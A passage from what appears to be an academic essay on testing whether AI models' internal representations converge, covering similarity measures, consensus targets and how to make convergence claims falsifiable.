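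Models may take much longer to satisfy strict criteria, so a low score on distances does not rule out an endpoint. Researchers would have to estimate the limit for each criterion, as in the first design, rather than only compare current models' scores.

The strictness of the first criterion also depends on the size of the neighbourhood relative to the set of inputs, $k/n$. Shi and colleagues suggest measuring how agreement changes with model size at several values of $k/n$. In a set of 100,000 inputs, for example, lists of 1,000, 100 and 10 neighbours cover 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% of the set. If larger models agree more only at 1%, the rise is limited to coarse structure. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) offers a version of RSA with adjustable weights for nearby and distant pairs, so local and global comparisons use the same kind of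 score. The weighted overlap proposed by You and colleagues could serve as an intermediate measure between neighbour lists and distances.

Researchers must make all these choices before anyone sees the scores, because preprocessing alone can reverse a trend. Shi and colleagues compared vision models with BLOOMZ language models, using layers halfway through each network. When they followed Huh and colleagues in both capping extreme activations and rescaling the vectors, the correlation between language-model size and alignment was 0.84 for neighbour overlap and 0.70 for CKA. When they only rescaled the vectors, the correlations were −0.92 and −1.00.

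Choosing which layers to compare is also difficult. Fixing them in advance avoids the inflated scores that come from searching for the best match, but Herbst and colleagues found that the last layers never gave the best match. In one of their comparisons, layer 21 of a vision model best matched layer 30 of a language model. A compromise could be to choose the layers using half of the inputs and score them on the other half, though scores such as CKA would still need calibration.

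Applying several criteria to the same models could also resolve apparent contradictions, such as one that Shi and colleagues mention about models that predict the forces between atoms. Edamadaka and colleagues found strong agreement between certain models when they averaged features over whole structures, but Li and Walsh found almost no overlap between similar models' neighbour lists for single atoms. The studies used different scores, data and levels of detail, any of which could explain the difference.

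### Common target

Pairwise scores show whether models are close to each other, but not whether they are approaching a particular representation. Testing that directly requires a target representation to compare them with. Bangachev and colleagues note that there is no consensus on what that target is, so the design proposed here estimates one from the models.

Researchers would average the centred kernels of models from several families, after scaling each kernel to the same overall size. They would then measure the CKA between this consensus kernel and models from unrelated families, with different developers, data and architectures. If there is a common endpoint, the unrelated models should become more similar to the consensus as they grow, and a second consensus built from other families should approach the first. If each group of families has its own endpoint, the two consensuses will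 remain dissimilar even as the models within each group become more alike.

Averaging can raise scores by itself. CKA is the cosine of the angle between two centred kernels, so if $M$ kernels have a CKA of $c$ with one another and with the kernel of a new model, the new model's CKA with their average is

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{\big(1 + (M-1)c\big)/M}}.$$

With $c = 0.25$, the new model's score is 0.25 against one kernel but 0.43 against the average of nine, although the new model is no closer to any of them. The score rises because averaging cancels some of what is peculiar to each model. Researchers must therefore use the same number of models in every consensus. As a ceiling, they should use the score of a model that was left out of the consensus but belongs to one of the families that formed it.

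If models are approaching a common endpoint, the consensus should also change less with each generation, with the changes shrinking toward zero. Researchers could test this by building a consensus from each generation of models and measuring how far it moves from one generation to the next. If the movements stay about the same size, the target is changing.

A consensus may still reflect developers' shared habits, but theory can sometimes supply a target that does not depend on any trained model. *Contextures* (2025) identifies the "reality" of the Platonic hypothesis with the leading eigenfunctions of a particular operator, much like the leading eigenvectors in the proof for JEPAs. It also measures how well a learned representation aligns with these eigenfunctions on a small standard dataset. Researchers can make a sharper prediction with such a target because they can specify it before training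 any models.

However, measuring distance from a known target raises the same question about limits. *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (2026) tracked the error of a network's representations over roughly 30 million training steps. The error fell smoothly and began to level off, but the study leaves open whether it followed a power law. The study did not test whether larger networks would get closer to the target.

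### What no finite test can settle

No finite set of scores can contradict the bare claim that a gap will eventually close, because the claim is about what happens as models grow without limit, and experiments only test models up to some size. Scores that seem to level off at 0.40 might start rising again at a size nobody has tried, and scores that follow a curve toward 0.50 might stop at 0.48.

A claim that specifies a rate is easier to test, but only if the rate is fast enough. Suppose the gap between two models is proportional to $x^{-0.1}$, where $x$ is their size. A tenfold increase in size would then reduce a gap of 0.50 only to about 0.40, and halving the gap would take a 1,024-fold increase. Over the sizes researchers can train, this would look much like a gap that never closes.

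The tendency reading can be adjusted in a similar way to fit the results. If the measured gap falls to 0.01, someone who believes in separate targets can place them 0.01 apart. Experiments can set an upper bound on the remaining gap but can't show that it is exactly zero. A bound is enough for many purposes. For example, researchers who want to transfer a probe between models need to know whether the mismatch is small enough for the probe to work, and could choose a tolerance on that basis.

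Tests also cover only the training recipes and inputs that researchers try. A single successful recipe whose models stay different from the rest could refute the claim that all successful models converge, if the claim specifies how fast and how closely they should converge, but no number of recipes that agree could prove it. Two models that match on photographs might also differ on inputs unlike any in the test.

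### How an endpoint claim can avoid refutation

Supporters of the common-endpoint reading can respond to an unfavourable result by redefining the endpoint. They can say that reaching it requires larger models or better data, compare nearest neighbours instead of distances, or exclude a model that doesn't converge. Each response could be correct, but if supporters can still use any of them after seeing the results, no result counts against the claim.

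Gröger and colleagues openly replaced the claim about global structure with one about neighbourhoods, which was a reasonable response to the evidence. But the scores that prompted the new claim cannot also be an independent test of it, so it needs to be tested on new models or new inputs.

To make an endpoint claim testable, its supporters would have to state:

- which recipes it covers, including how much information the data must contain and what performance a model must reach
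- the path along which the gap closes, such as size, data or length of training
- the criterion, with its inputs, layers, preprocessing and tolerance
- how fast the gap should shrink, or how large it should be at a given size
- the result that would lead them to give up the claim

An invented prediction might cover vision models with 1 to 100 billion parameters, trained on any of four named photograph collections with any of three named objectives. Under this prediction, neighbour overlap between recipes, measured with lists covering 1% of 10,000 new photographs, would be within 0.05 of the ceiling at 100 billion parameters, and the shortfall would halve with every tenfold increase in size. The ceiling itself would rise toward 1 at a stated rate. A shortfall of 0.10 at 100 billion parameters would refute this version, whatever happened at larger sizes.

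The claim that the common endpoint is also a model of reality needs a further criterion. As *The Concept of Representation in ML* argues, the Platonic hypothesis does not yet supply one. Its supporters could do so by naming independently measured facts that the representations should reflect.

Supporters of the tendency reading who deny that there is an endpoint would also have to name two training recipes, a criterion, and a gap below which the models will not go. Such commitments are practical. Shi and colleagues preregistered the predictions, tolerances and decision rules for their experiments.
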